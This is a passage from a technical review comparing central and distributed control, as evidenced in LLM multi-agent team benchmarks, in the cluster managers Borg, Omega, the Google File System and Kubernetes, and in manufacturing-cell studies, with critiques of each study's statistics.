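|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
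| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Centralised teams, each made up of an orchestrator and three helpers, had an average success rate of 44.0% with each benchmark weighted equally, compared with 45.5% for single agents. The difference varied widely by benchmark. The teams scored 28 percentage points higher than single agents on Finance Agent, but almost 29 points lower on PlanCraft.

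Kim and colleagues examined records of the runs to find out why. A financial question divides naturally into parts. One helper can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent takes three turns to make a diorite wall in Minecraft: it looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one helper to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

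Most of the gain on Finance Agent came from using more than one agent. Decentralised teams improved on the single agent by 74.5%, and even independent teams improved on it by 57%. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, with decentralised teams scoring 41.5% lower and independent teams 70% lower. Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus, and slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration was tested on only 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, giving a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so small differences on that benchmark mean little.

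### Overhead

The best-known finding against central control in Kim and colleagues' study is that centralised teams took 285% more turns per task than single agents, averaging 27.7 rather than 7.2. In each turn, an agent reasons and then responds. The overhead was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised teams, whose agents debate as equals, and 515% for hybrids. Centralised teams didn't necessarily take almost four times as long, since helpers can take their turns at the same time. Their overhead was also barely higher than that of decentralised teams, so nearly all of it comes from communicating, which teams do with or without a controller.

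The study's budgets may not have been as equal as its design required. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the maximum number of iterations and the number of reasoning tokens, but their settings allowed a single agent 10 iterations per task and the three helpers in a centralised team 45 between them. One table also shows almost the same overall success rate for centralised teams and single agents, but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens for the teams. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the budget did not count messages between agents. Some of their gain on Finance Agent could then be due to extra computing. The extra tokens would also weaken Kim and colleagues' explanation for the loss on PlanCraft, which is that messages used up tokens the agents needed for reasoning.

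### Errors that the orchestrator catches

Kim and colleagues give centralised teams a "trace-level error amplification" of 4.4, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 17.2 for independent teams and 1 for a single agent. They define this as the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the record of each run. It doesn't count wrong answers, which the study measures with a separate task-level ratio, a team's share of failed tasks divided by a single agent's. That ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3, but it varied a lot between tasks. The success rates above give centralised teams a ratio of 0.57 on Finance Agent and 1.66 on PlanCraft.

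The trace-level measure is also hard to interpret because it measures the work that coordination failures cause, yet independent teams scored by far the highest on it. Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures in these teams because their agents never communicate.

The study's counts of specific errors are clearer evidence for central control. Agents failed to use something they had already established in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams, compared with 11.2% in decentralised teams, 24.1% in independent teams and a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Centralised teams also contradicted themselves least often. Their orchestrator receives every helper's report, so it can notice when one contradicts another, an advantage it shares with the warehouse controller that has a record of the whole floor. Coordination failures, such as two agents taking on the same job, occurred in 1.8% of cases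 in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised teams. The rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams, probably because they had to follow two sets of rules at once.

Fewer errors of these kinds did not reliably lead to more completed tasks. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes to success when the others stay the same. Error amplification had no significant effect by itself or in combination with the number of tools a task required. It did have a significant effect in combination with the single agent's success rate. Structures with high amplification did relatively worse on tasks that one agent already did well. But the researchers gave each structure the same amplification and overhead values on every benchmark. With only five structures, the regression had little chance of separating the effect of amplification from that of overhead.

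### When a single agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that a team stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It makes sense because a team adds mistakes of its own, and there are fewer failures for it to fix when a single agent already does well.

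The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The term that measures this saturation was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The term that remained significant shows only that success rates are higher on tasks that single agents do well, which is unsurprising. Central control also doesn't guarantee a gain on tasks that single agents do poorly. Single agents succeeded on only 34% of Terminal-Bench tasks, and centralised teams did worse.

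The regression correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back for testing. On BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best for each of three newer models. Centralised teams beat single agents by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2, 8 with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 14 with Gemini 3.0 Flash, although the older models had shown almost no average gain on the same benchmark. Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the figures for particular tasks may be out of date.

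### How many helpers one orchestrator can use

The regression covers teams of at most four agents, too few to test whether central control can scale. Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller test with one to nine agents and two Google models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell, though centralised teams were steadier. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little from having more than five agents.

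The paper also gives a formula for the total number of turns, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents. By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, nearly 22 times as many as a single agent. But the paper fitted the formula to the averages for whole structures, so the steep curve may reflect the difference between working alone and debating more than the effect of adding a helper. In a centralised team with a fixed number of rounds, turns should grow roughly in proportion to the number of helpers.

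*Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested saturation more directly by keeping the same orchestrator and changing how many helpers it consulted. The tasks were short programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. The orchestrator, GPT-5 Mini, chose from 25 other models, read their solutions and wrote its own answer.

| Helpers consulted | Right on the first attempt | Right at least once in three attempts |
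|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| 4 | 83.0% | 85.3% |
| 8 | 60.3% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 60.6% | 83.1% |

With eight helpers, the orchestrator did far worse than alone. Three attempts were nearly always enough to make up the loss, so it could still solve most of the problems, but it had become unreliable. Wong and colleagues conclude that eight answers were more than it could combine.

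The sudden drop between four and eight helpers, with no further drop at 16, could also mean that some attempts ran out of room in the orchestrator's window, which held only 16,384 tokens. Each helper had up to 4,096 tokens for a programming task, so four replies of the maximum length would exactly fill the window. However, the helpers returned only their final solutions, which were probably much shorter. The experiment did not vary the window size, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. If room was the problem, a larger window would raise the limit. The longest prompts in the *SSR* experiment were almost four times the size of this window.

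The number of agents available mattered much less than the number consulted. When the orchestrator consulted two helpers at a time, its first-attempt success rate stayed between 82.4% and 82.8% whether it could choose from 10 models or 100. When it consulted eight, the rate fell from 75% with 10 models to 55% with 50, then recovered to 61% with 100. A central orchestrator can therefore work with a large pool of agents if it needs only a few of them for each task. A warehouse controller doesn't have this advantage, because it has to keep track of every robot.

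Long reports lowered the orchestrator's accuracy even with only two helpers. When the helpers sent their full reasoning along with their answers, the orchestrator's first-attempt success fell from 95.3% to 78.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 85.9% to 80.9% on MBPP+. This supports condensing reports before they reach the orchestrator, as long as they keep the information it needs.

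*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) studied that risk on a much larger scale, but in simulation. A language model was given up to 1,000 subtasks, some of which depended on the results of others. The model had to divide them among at most 100 agents and decide how much of each result to pass on. A program then calculated the quality, time and cost of the plan without running any agents. If the plan did not pass on a result that another agent needed, the program halved the quality of that input, and the loss carried through to later subtasks.

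Ren and colleagues found that preserving essential information mattered more than adding agents, and that working in parallel helped less as coordination failures accumulated. The halving is an assumption, and the size of the effect partly depends on it. To check the simulator, they compared its scores with the quality of real runs for six models and found a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.95 depending on which model was left out. The simulator is probably useful for finding missing handovers, but less trustworthy for measuring how much large teams lose.

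Other experiments also found uneven gains from larger teams. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but teams of three beat teams of five when they used one model, and teams of five eventually beat teams of seven when they used another. Each increase in team size raised the cost. In *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), the orchestrator created more helpers for more complex tasks and matched the team's structure to the task's, but the team did not reliably outperform a single agent.

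How agents are organised still matters when the models are much more capable. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. The last explored several lines of reasoning before a team checked each promising answer. Agents that collaborate from the start tend to settle on one idea too early, as people did in Mason and colleagues' number-guessing groups. In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which arrangement did better depended on the task, and the two differed by up to 13 percentage points.

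### Errors that begin with the orchestrator

An orchestrator can catch its helpers' mistakes, but it can also pass its own mistakes on to all of them. If it misreads a question about this year's accounts as one about last year's, all three helpers will look up the wrong year. Their reports will agree, and the wrong answer will look well supported. The person at the centre of one of Leavitt's wheel groups did the same kind of damage by misleading the group.

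Language models may be especially vulnerable to this. Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong, and that agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that such agents may reinforce each other's errors until they reach a false consensus. According to Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, an invented fact or a misdirected message can spread through so many rounds that the original error becomes hard to trace. These arguments also apply to teams without an orchestrator, and none includes a rate for errors that start at the centre.

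Experiments that change the quality of the orchestrator provide some indirect evidence, but their results conflict. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) used GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. When a small orchestrator could reason before it acted, the team scored 23.0 with the smallest helpers and 23.6 with helpers almost 20 times as large. Letting the orchestrator reason added 8% to the response time, while letting the helpers reason added 77%. These results suggest that developers should devote their computing power to the orchestrator.

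Kim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, strong helpers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak helpers under a strong one. The differences were only 2 to 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 100 tasks.

A model that solves problems well can still be a poor orchestrator. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a large Qwen model solved 93% of one set of mathematics problems by itself. As an orchestrator combining answers from all the helpers on a tight budget, it got 33% right on a sample of 15, and 20% on a tighter budget. DeepSeek v3.2 got 93% right under both budgets. The sample was tiny, but the large gap suggests that developers should test a model as an orchestrator before relying on it in that role.

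None of these experiments stopped the orchestrator during a task, so they don't test De Florio's objection that everything depends on one entity. The damage from stopping it would probably depend on where the software kept the plan. If the plan existed only in the orchestrator's context window, a replica would need a copy of that text to take over.

### Developers' accounts of larger teams

Developers have described much larger teams than researchers have tested. Their accounts are of systems that worked, usually without a comparison group, but they show where the developers ran into limits.

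In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes a lead agent that sends several helpers to search for information at the same time. The lead waits for each group to finish before it continues. This keeps coordination simple, but one slow search can delay the whole system, and the lead can't redirect a helper during its search. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

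In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reports that it began with agents of equal status that chose their own work from a shared file. The agents locked the file for too long while updating it, so 20 of them did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out without coordinating with one another. This allowed hundreds of agents to work on one project. Cursor also tried an integrator that checked and combined everyone's work, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Agents of equal status can therefore congest a shared file, as they can a shared radio channel, and a central reviewer can slow down a team that benefits from central planning.

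Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also favours some hierarchy. Agents work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They currently have more trouble when they work as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest team, with one lead and 999 helpers, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check step by step. An earlier team of dozens of agents had taken 11 days, with a researcher directing the work and a platform designed for such projects. The 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours with general-purpose tools and used a third as many output tokens. The developers helped them by providing 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier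 proof. The two runs also used different models, so the time saved does not measure what the extra agents contributed.

The developers told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. If each helper had asked one question an hour, the lead would have received one every 3.6 seconds. Instead, the agents did much of their coordination through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes for one another and recorded finished work. A program checked the proofs, so the lead didn't have to. The team had central information and a central authority, but most routine messages did not need the lead's attention. Anthropic's earlier attempts at the proof had failed when agents lost track of the state of the project, a problem that a shared record helps to prevent.

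Hardware limited the size of the team before the lead did. When all the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the developers had to stop or restart them. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine removed that limit. But every request to the language model, the database or the store of finished proofs still passed through a single gateway, so a failure there could have stopped all 1,000 agents, including the lead.

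## Measurements from the central controllers of large computer systems

Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents was small compared with a data centre, where a single controller, a program called a cluster manager, may direct 10,000 machines or more. The machines are the agents. They report how much processing power and memory they have free, and they run the programs that the cluster manager sends them. If someone asks for 500 copies of a web server, the cluster manager searches the latest reports for machines with enough room and tells them to start the copies. When a machine breaks down, the cluster manager moves its work to other machines.

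Google and Amazon have published detailed accounts of the central controllers of large computer systems. These accounts cover more real machines than any laboratory could afford, but the companies' own engineers wrote them, and they describe systems that had succeeded.

### A file system with one master

*The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) describes a system for storing very large files on cheap computers. The system split each file into 64-megabyte chunks and kept three copies of every chunk on different storage machines. A single controller, the master, recorded which chunks made up each file and where the copies were. The largest installations had over 1,000 storage machines and 300 terabytes of disk space, and hundreds of other machines used them continuously.

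To read a file, a program got the locations of its chunks from the master and then fetched the chunks directly from the storage machines. It usually requested several locations at once and kept them for a while, so it seldom had to contact the master again. In a small test, 16 machines read a total of 94 megabytes a second, about 75% of the capacity of the network link between them and the storage machines. The master's connection could carry only 12.5 megabytes a second, so reading would have been much slower if the data had passed through the master.

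The master kept all its records in memory, which made it fast. It needed less than 64 bytes for each 64-megabyte chunk, or about a millionth of the data's size. If each chunk is stored three times, 300 terabytes of disk hold about 1.6 million chunks, and their records take up about 100 megabytes.

Ghemawat and colleagues chose a single master because it made the design much simpler and could use global information to decide where to put chunks. At first they also tried to keep a permanent central record of where every chunk was, but they gave this up because the record kept going wrong as machines failed, restarted and changed names. Instead, the master polled each machine for the contents of its disks whenever the master started up. The master still held all the information, but it relied on each machine's report of what was on that machine's disks.

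One early overload occurred on a few storage machines rather than on the master. They held the only copies of a program's file, which was a single chunk, and couldn't keep up with the requests when hundreds of machines started the program at once. The engineers solved this by storing more copies of such files and staggering the start times.

Small files eventually became a problem for the master in Google's file system, which kept its records in memory. At 64 bytes for each file and 64 for its chunk, a hundred terabytes of data in 64-megabyte files needs at most 200 megabytes of records. The same data in one-megabyte files needs up to 12.8 gigabytes, and the machines in the 2003 test had only 2 gigabytes of memory. As Google added services such as email, it had many more small files to store. The master could also handle only a few thousand operations a second at first, while a single data-processing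 job could have a thousand tasks opening files at once.

Google's engineers made the master several times faster, and later let several masters share one pool of storage machines, with each application dividing its files among the masters. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the system reached about 50 million files and 10 petabytes before Google replaced it with Colossus, which divides the records among several masters. De Florio's scaling objection therefore eventually proved correct, but the single master lasted for most of a decade. Its simplicity also allowed a team of three to get the system ready for use in less than a year.

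### Borg: 10,000 machines under one controller

Google's cluster manager, Borg, makes harder decisions than the file system's master because it chooses where every program runs. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that each controller managed a group of machines called a cell, typically about 10,000 machines and sometimes many more. Several cells received over 10,000 new tasks (running copies of a program) a minute. A busy controller used 10 to 14 processor cores and up to 50 gibibytes of memory, a tiny fraction of its cell's resources. Verma and colleagues didn't know where the ultimate limit was, because they had removed every limit they had approached.

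To reduce the communication load, the controller polls each machine for a report every few seconds, which lets it control the rate at which reports arrive. If the machines reported on their own schedules, thousands of them might do so at once after an outage. The drawback of polling is that the controller's information is always slightly old, although 95% of the intervals between reports were under 10 seconds.

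Borg also runs five replicas of the controller and divides the machines among them for polling. Each machine sends a complete report every time, so a lost message does no lasting harm. The replica that receives the report sends the elected leader only the changes, so the leader has much less to process.

Other methods reduce the work of choosing machines. If a job has 1,000 identical tasks, checking each one against 10,000 machines would take 10 million checks. Borg checks one task for the whole group, which cuts this to 10,000. It also saves each machine's score until the machine or the task changes in an important way. It examines machines in random order and stops once it has found enough suitable ones, so it may miss the best machine in the cell.

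Verma and colleagues tested these three shortcuts on a simulator that contained the real controller's code and used data from working cells. Placing a cell's entire workload from scratch took a few hundred seconds. With the shortcuts switched off, the scheduler hadn't finished after three days. In normal operation it only has to place the tasks that are waiting, which usually takes less than half a second. A new task typically took 25 seconds to start, but installing its software took about 80% of that time, so a faster controller would have made little difference.

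The controller was available 99.99% of the time, which amounts to about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The model of five replicas that fail independently gives 0.3 seconds. Part of the difference must come from takeovers, which typically took 10 seconds and could take up to a minute in a large cell. Verma and colleagues don't report the downtime by cause, so it isn't clear how much came from common-cause failures.

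Those 53 minutes did much less damage than they would in a warehouse where robots stop when they receive no instructions. Borg's machines keep running their current tasks even if all five replicas of the controller fail, and software on each machine can restart a task that crashes. But until a controller is running again, nobody can start or change a job, and tasks from broken machines cannot be moved to other machines.

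Verma and colleagues also measured how many more machines Google would need if it divided them into smaller groups. They took the workloads of 15 real cells and removed simulated machines until the work no longer fitted, then repeated this with the work divided in various ways. Keeping important services apart from less urgent work would have required 20% to 30% more machines in the median cell. Services reserve capacity for rare surges in demand, and in a shared cell other work can use that capacity in the meantime. Giving the largest users their own cells would have required 20% to 150% more machines, even if only users with at least 100 tebibytes of memory got one. Google avoids needing these extra machines by letting one controller assign work across the whole pool.

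### When one slow decision holds up the rest

Google had begun to look for an alternative to a single scheduler before it published the Borg paper. *Omega* (Schwarzkopf, Konwinski and colleagues, 2013) explains that Google's clusters ran two kinds of job. Service jobs, such as web services, might run for months, so it was worth taking time, sometimes tens of seconds, to work out how to spread their tasks over machines that were unlikely to fail together. Batch jobs, which did a calculation and then finished, made up more than 80% of all jobs. Many were short and needed only a quick, rough placement, but with a single scheduler they could get stuck behind a service job. This is called head-of-line blocking, and it can cause long waits even when the scheduler's average utilisation is moderate.

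Omega's solution was to run several schedulers at once, each with its own copy of the record of the whole cluster. A scheduler picks machines using its copy and submits the changes to the master record. If another scheduler has already taken some of the same capacity, those changes fail and the scheduler tries again. In a warehouse, two dispatchers could both choose robot 17, and the second to record the choice would have to find another robot.

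Schwarzkopf and colleagues compared this design with others in simulations based on the workloads of three Google clusters. When a single scheduler spent the same time on every job, lengthening that time made all jobs wait longer, until the scheduler could no longer keep up. Giving batch jobs a faster procedure within the same scheduler reduced average waits to a level comparable to Omega's, although some batch jobs still got stuck behind service jobs.

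In simulation, a two-level design modelled on Mesos, an open-source system in which a central allocator offers free machines to separate schedulers, did worse than Omega. The allocator offered nearly everything to one scheduler at a time. While the service scheduler was considering its offer, the batch scheduler had only leftovers, and the simulation abandoned some jobs after 1,000 attempts to place them. Adding a layer of schedulers worsened performance because each scheduler lacked information about the whole cluster and could lock the others out.

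With one batch scheduler and one service scheduler, Omega could handle 2.5, 6 and 9.5 times the original rate of batch jobs on the three clusters. These figures show how much room for growth Omega had, but Schwarzkopf and colleagues give no matching figures for a single scheduler, so the two can't be compared. A more realistic simulation, which used production code and recorded workloads, compared one batch scheduler with three. The single batch scheduler became saturated when the decision time per job reached about 4 seconds, and the three when it reached about 15. Conflicts were rare, at about one for every ten successful updates.

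Conflicts became a problem when decisions were slow. On one of Google's largest and busiest clusters, when service jobs took about 10 seconds each to place, they needed at least one retry on average because other schedulers had changed the record in the meantime. The jobs then missed their 30-second target for waiting time, although their scheduler still had spare capacity. Schwarzkopf and colleagues doubted that the design could easily support hundreds of schedulers. They also accepted that central control makes it easier to guarantee properties such as fairness across the whole cluster.

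The 2013 Omega paper warned that relying on a single scheduler would eventually limit cluster growth. Two years later, Verma and colleagues wrote that scalability had not yet been a problem for Borg, partly because Borg had moved towards Omega's design. Its scheduler had become a separate program that worked on a copy of the record, and the controller rejected any assignments based on out-of-date information. Google had also recently made it possible to use different schedulers for different kinds of work.

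Neither paper tests a less centralised system on the same workload at full scale. The nearest comparison is with Microsoft's Apollo, which gives each batch job its own scheduler and seemed to run on clusters of similar size. Verma and colleagues, who built Borg, thought Apollo could probably accept new tasks at a higher rate, but they had no measurements to support this.

### Kubernetes and clusters of 100,000 machines

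Many of Borg's engineers went on to build Kubernetes, a widely used open-source cluster manager. It keeps its central record in a database, normally etcd, and programs called API servers handle all requests to read or change that record. A scheduler assigns small units of work, called pods, to physical or virtual machines. Other central programs, called controllers in Kubernetes, carry out jobs such as replacing failed pods.

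The open-source version has a limit of 5,000 machines per cluster, according to an Amazon job advertisement on AbilityLinks. Commercial versions have higher limits. Google Cloud raised its limit from 15,000 to 65,000 in November 2024, and Amazon announced support for 100,000 in July 2025. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes the largest documented cluster, an experimental one with 130,000 machines, twice the number that Google officially supported.

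The central record seems to saturate first. Massri and Różacki warn that at this size, requests to read the record can overwhelm the database. Just tracking which machines were running took 13,000 updates a second, one from each machine every ten seconds. Google used a database based on Spanner, its own distributed database, and found no bottleneck in it. Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, in *Under the hood*, explain that Amazon can add API servers to handle more reads, but etcd limits the rate of writes. Neither company reports enlarging an unmodified cluster until it failed, so the conclusion that the record saturates first rests mainly on which parts the engineers had to rebuild.

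In its version of etcd, Amazon replaced Raft, which normally keeps the replicas in agreement, with a faster internal service. It also moved the database from disk into memory and put the busiest types of record into separate databases, which raised the rate of writes up to fivefold. Both companies also used a newer Kubernetes feature that lets API servers answer many requests from their own copies, after checking that these are up to date. Amazon reported that this made requests for lists of records three times faster and reduced the servers' processor use by 30%.

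The scheduler is the next obvious limit. Most of the central programs can work on many items in parallel, but the standard scheduler places pods one at a time to avoid errors. Each decision also takes longer when there are more machines. Amazon tuned the scheduler to place 500 pods a second with 100,000 machines. At that rate, placing one pod on every machine takes 200 seconds. Google's test cluster reached 1,000 pods a second at its fastest and started 130,000 pods in 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

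Amazon's engineers also saw a breakdown that simple queueing formulas leave out. Some of the central programs kept a shared copy of the record, and long searches locked it, which made incoming updates wait. Queues and memory use grew until the programs suffered what Jeedigunta and colleagues call "congestive collapse". Better indexes shortened the searches, and processing updates in batches let the programs handle them up to ten times faster.

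Both companies tested services that they sell, using workloads they designed themselves. Massri and Różacki report that many customers already run clusters of 20,000 to 65,000 machines, which is better evidence of everyday use than a single test at 130,000. Google Cloud's *Best practices for planning for large GKE clusters* states that above 15,000 machines, customers can't use the feature that automatically adds and removes machines, and that each pod should normally have a machine to itself. A cluster with fewer machines but dozens of pods on each might therefore put as much load on the controller as a larger one.

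### How much is still central

Whether these systems count as centralised depends on which of the three properties matters: central information, central decisions or central computing.

| Method | Information | Decisions | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep bulk data away from the controller | Central | Central | Central for control, spread for data |
| Send only changes | Central | Central | Partly spread |
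| Cache answers and scores | Central, with copies | Central | Partly spread |
| Divide the record by type | Central in effect | Central | Spread |
| Divide the files or machines among controllers | Separate | Separate | Spread |
| Run several schedulers on one record | Central | Spread, with a central check | Spread |

The first four methods leave one authority in charge. In Google's file system, machines sent files directly to one another, so the system was no longer a star network for data, but the master still decided where everything went. Caching does loosen central control a little, because a client could go on using a cached answer after the master had made a change. Amazon's separate databases still form one record, because every request goes through the same set of API servers.

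Dividing the files or machines among controllers keeps control central only within each part. Google did this when it added masters to its file system, and applications had to work out which master to use. Omega is harder to classify. It has no central allocator, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of central control, but its schedulers share one record of the whole cluster and can't act until their changes to it succeed. This design keeps the global information that supporters of central control value most and removes the queue for a single decision-maker.

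Operators also have reasons to keep clusters smaller than the controller could manage. Verma and colleagues write that Google limited the size of its cells mainly to stop operators' mistakes and other failures from spreading. Amazon likewise recommends that customers divide most ordinary applications among independent cells. It makes an exception for training large AI models, where thousands of chips must work together and splitting a job between clusters makes scheduling and repairs harder.

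Google expects demand to level off at around 100,000 machines per cluster because of the electricity they need. Massri and Różacki give a figure of 2,700 watts for one of Nvidia's recent AI chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need 270 megawatts, which is easier to supply to several data centres than to one. Google is therefore developing software that assigns jobs across several clusters, which would add a layer of control above each cluster's controller.

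## Engineering case studies: adding agents and changing the rules

De Florio considers central control hard to reconfigure because each new agent needs its own line to the controller. Adding one line takes little work, though, and updating the controller's software takes more. Engineers may have to revise the controller's model of the floor, rewrite part of its program, and then test that the old robots still work alongside the new one.

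The amount of work depends on the change. A 101st robot identical to the first 100 may need only a new entry in a list. A robot of a new type, such as a pallet carrier twice as wide as the others, can invalidate assumptions about aisles and crossings built into the program. A new rule, such as a lower speed limit, changes how every robot in the fleet behaves.

The literature on factory control tends to treat all of this as a single property, called flexibility or modifiability. A 1991 review by Dilts, Boyd and Whorms qualitatively compared the modifiability and fault tolerance of central control, strict hierarchies, hierarchies whose members can also deal with each other, and heterarchies. Central control did badly on both counts. *Worker Robot Cooperation and Integration into the Manufacturing Workcell* (2024) repeats that central control restricts flexibility and extensibility, and adds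 that engineers can extend a strict hierarchy only at its lower and middle levels. According to *KAPPS* (2026), distributed control copes better because each agent decides by its own logic, so a change can be handled locally without reorganising the whole system. These are all judgements about designs, and far fewer studies measure the effort a change takes.

### A new product and a new machine

The most useful measurements come from a laboratory cell that assembled electrical meter boxes with two robots and a rotating table. Chirn and McFarlane (2005), in *Evaluating Holonic Control Systems*, compared central and distributed control of the cell. The central controller was a single program that stepped through the whole process. In the distributed version, each machine and each product had its own software component. A product's component looked up the next task and sent a request to a suitable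 machine. If the machine was busy, the component waited two seconds and tried again.

Both versions began by making a product from two parts. The researchers then introduced a product with a third part, which required a new machine to flip the work over. Finally, the cell had to make both products at the same time, in any order. The researchers measured the size of the software by counting each line that controlled something or tested a condition as one, and each line that only processed data as a half.

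| Stage | Central: size | Distributed: size | Distributed: size with repeated templates counted once | Central: code reused | Distributed: code reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part product | 315 | 2,055 | 1,507 | – | – |
| Three-part product and new machine | 497 | 2,407 | 1,585 | 40% | 95% |
| Both products together | 595 | 2,407 | 1,585 | 90% | 100% |

At the second stage, about 60% of the central program, or roughly 298 weighted lines, was new. The distributed version's 95% reuse figure seems to count each template once, which gives only 78 new lines. Counting every copy would raise this to 352, more than the central program needed, but copying a template takes little work, so 78 is the fairer figure.

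Making both products together required no change to the distributed software, because each product's component could send its requests whatever else was in the cell. The central program had to allow for two products being there at once, and it grew by 98 lines. (It therefore can't have reused more than 84% of its code, slightly less than the paper's 90%.)

However, the distributed version needed much more code initially, because every component needed software for communicating and making decisions. Over all three stages, the central version took about 711 weighted lines of new code and the distributed version 1,585. If later changes needed as much new code on average as these two did, the distributed version's total would fall below the central version's only at the eighth change. A cell that makes the same product for years might never reach that point, though a company that reused the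 communication software in other cells would reach it sooner.

Lines of code are also a crude measure of cost. Chirn and McFarlane did not count the hours spent on programming and testing, or the production lost while the cell was out of use. They left out scheduling and planning, where a central record is most useful. They acknowledged that their choice of a conventional design for comparison was subjective.

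That choice matters because the two versions differed in more than who made the decisions. The central program was one large block, while the distributed software was divided into modules. Engineers can divide a central program into modules, one for each machine, and still have one controller make all the decisions. Google did something similar when it made Borg's scheduler a separate program. The experiment therefore supports modular software at least as strongly as it supports decentralised control.

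### Conflicting counts of code

Neil Duffie's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried several forms of control in the 1980s. *Control Theoretic Analysis of Highly Distributed Manufacturing Control Systems* (Falú-Cruz, 2014) lists a centralised manufacturing cell in 1984, a hierarchical system in 1985 and a heterarchical system for a group of machines in 1986. Duffie and Piper compared the three forms in 1987 and, according to So, found that the heterarchical approach needed substantially fewer lines of code than either of the others. No other paper known to So explicitly compared heterarchical control with the alternatives.

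Chirn and McFarlane found the opposite. Their distributed software was initially over six times the size of the central program, possibly because they gave every component its own code for communicating and making decisions. The Wisconsin group also seems to have built its systems one after another, so its programmers may have learned from the earlier ones. The size of a program doesn't show how much of it has to change, because a large program may need only one new module and a small one may need rewriting throughout.

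In a hierarchy, So explains, engineers usually fix the relationships between levels early on, and each module depends on detailed knowledge of its neighbours. This makes the system harder to modify, debug and test. Falú-Cruz adds that large hierarchies need databases that stay current and free of errors, which makes changes expensive. However, a company can introduce a hierarchy gradually, adding layers as it needs them.

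Few researchers have tried to settle these questions by measurement. Chirn and McFarlane suggest that one reason is a research culture that emphasises producing new designs over testing them. They also suspect that the shortage of evaluations partly explains why industry had adopted so few holonic systems. *Complexity metrics for manufacturing control architectures based on software and information flow* (2005) likewise calls for measures that would let engineers compare designs before building them. It applies measures from software engineering to one system for delivering materials and another for distributed scheduling.

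### What a new type of robot changes

Adding a new type of agent can take a lot of work under any form of control, as the example of the wide pallet carrier shows. The warehouse controller would need the carrier's width, speed and turning circle, and a list of the jobs it could do. The traffic rules would also have to cover its encounters with the existing robots. If the warehouse already had three types of robot, engineers would have to test four new kinds of encounter, three between the carrier and the existing types and one between two carriers.

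Under decentralised control, the robots would still have the same encounters, but the rules for handling them would be programmed into the robots. If the existing robots could already give way to anything in their path, engineers might have to program only the new, wide robot. But if it needed more room than the old rules allowed, they would have to update every robot that might meet it. According to So, heterarchical systems that combine different kinds of computer can also run into incompatible data formats, communication protocols and operating systems.

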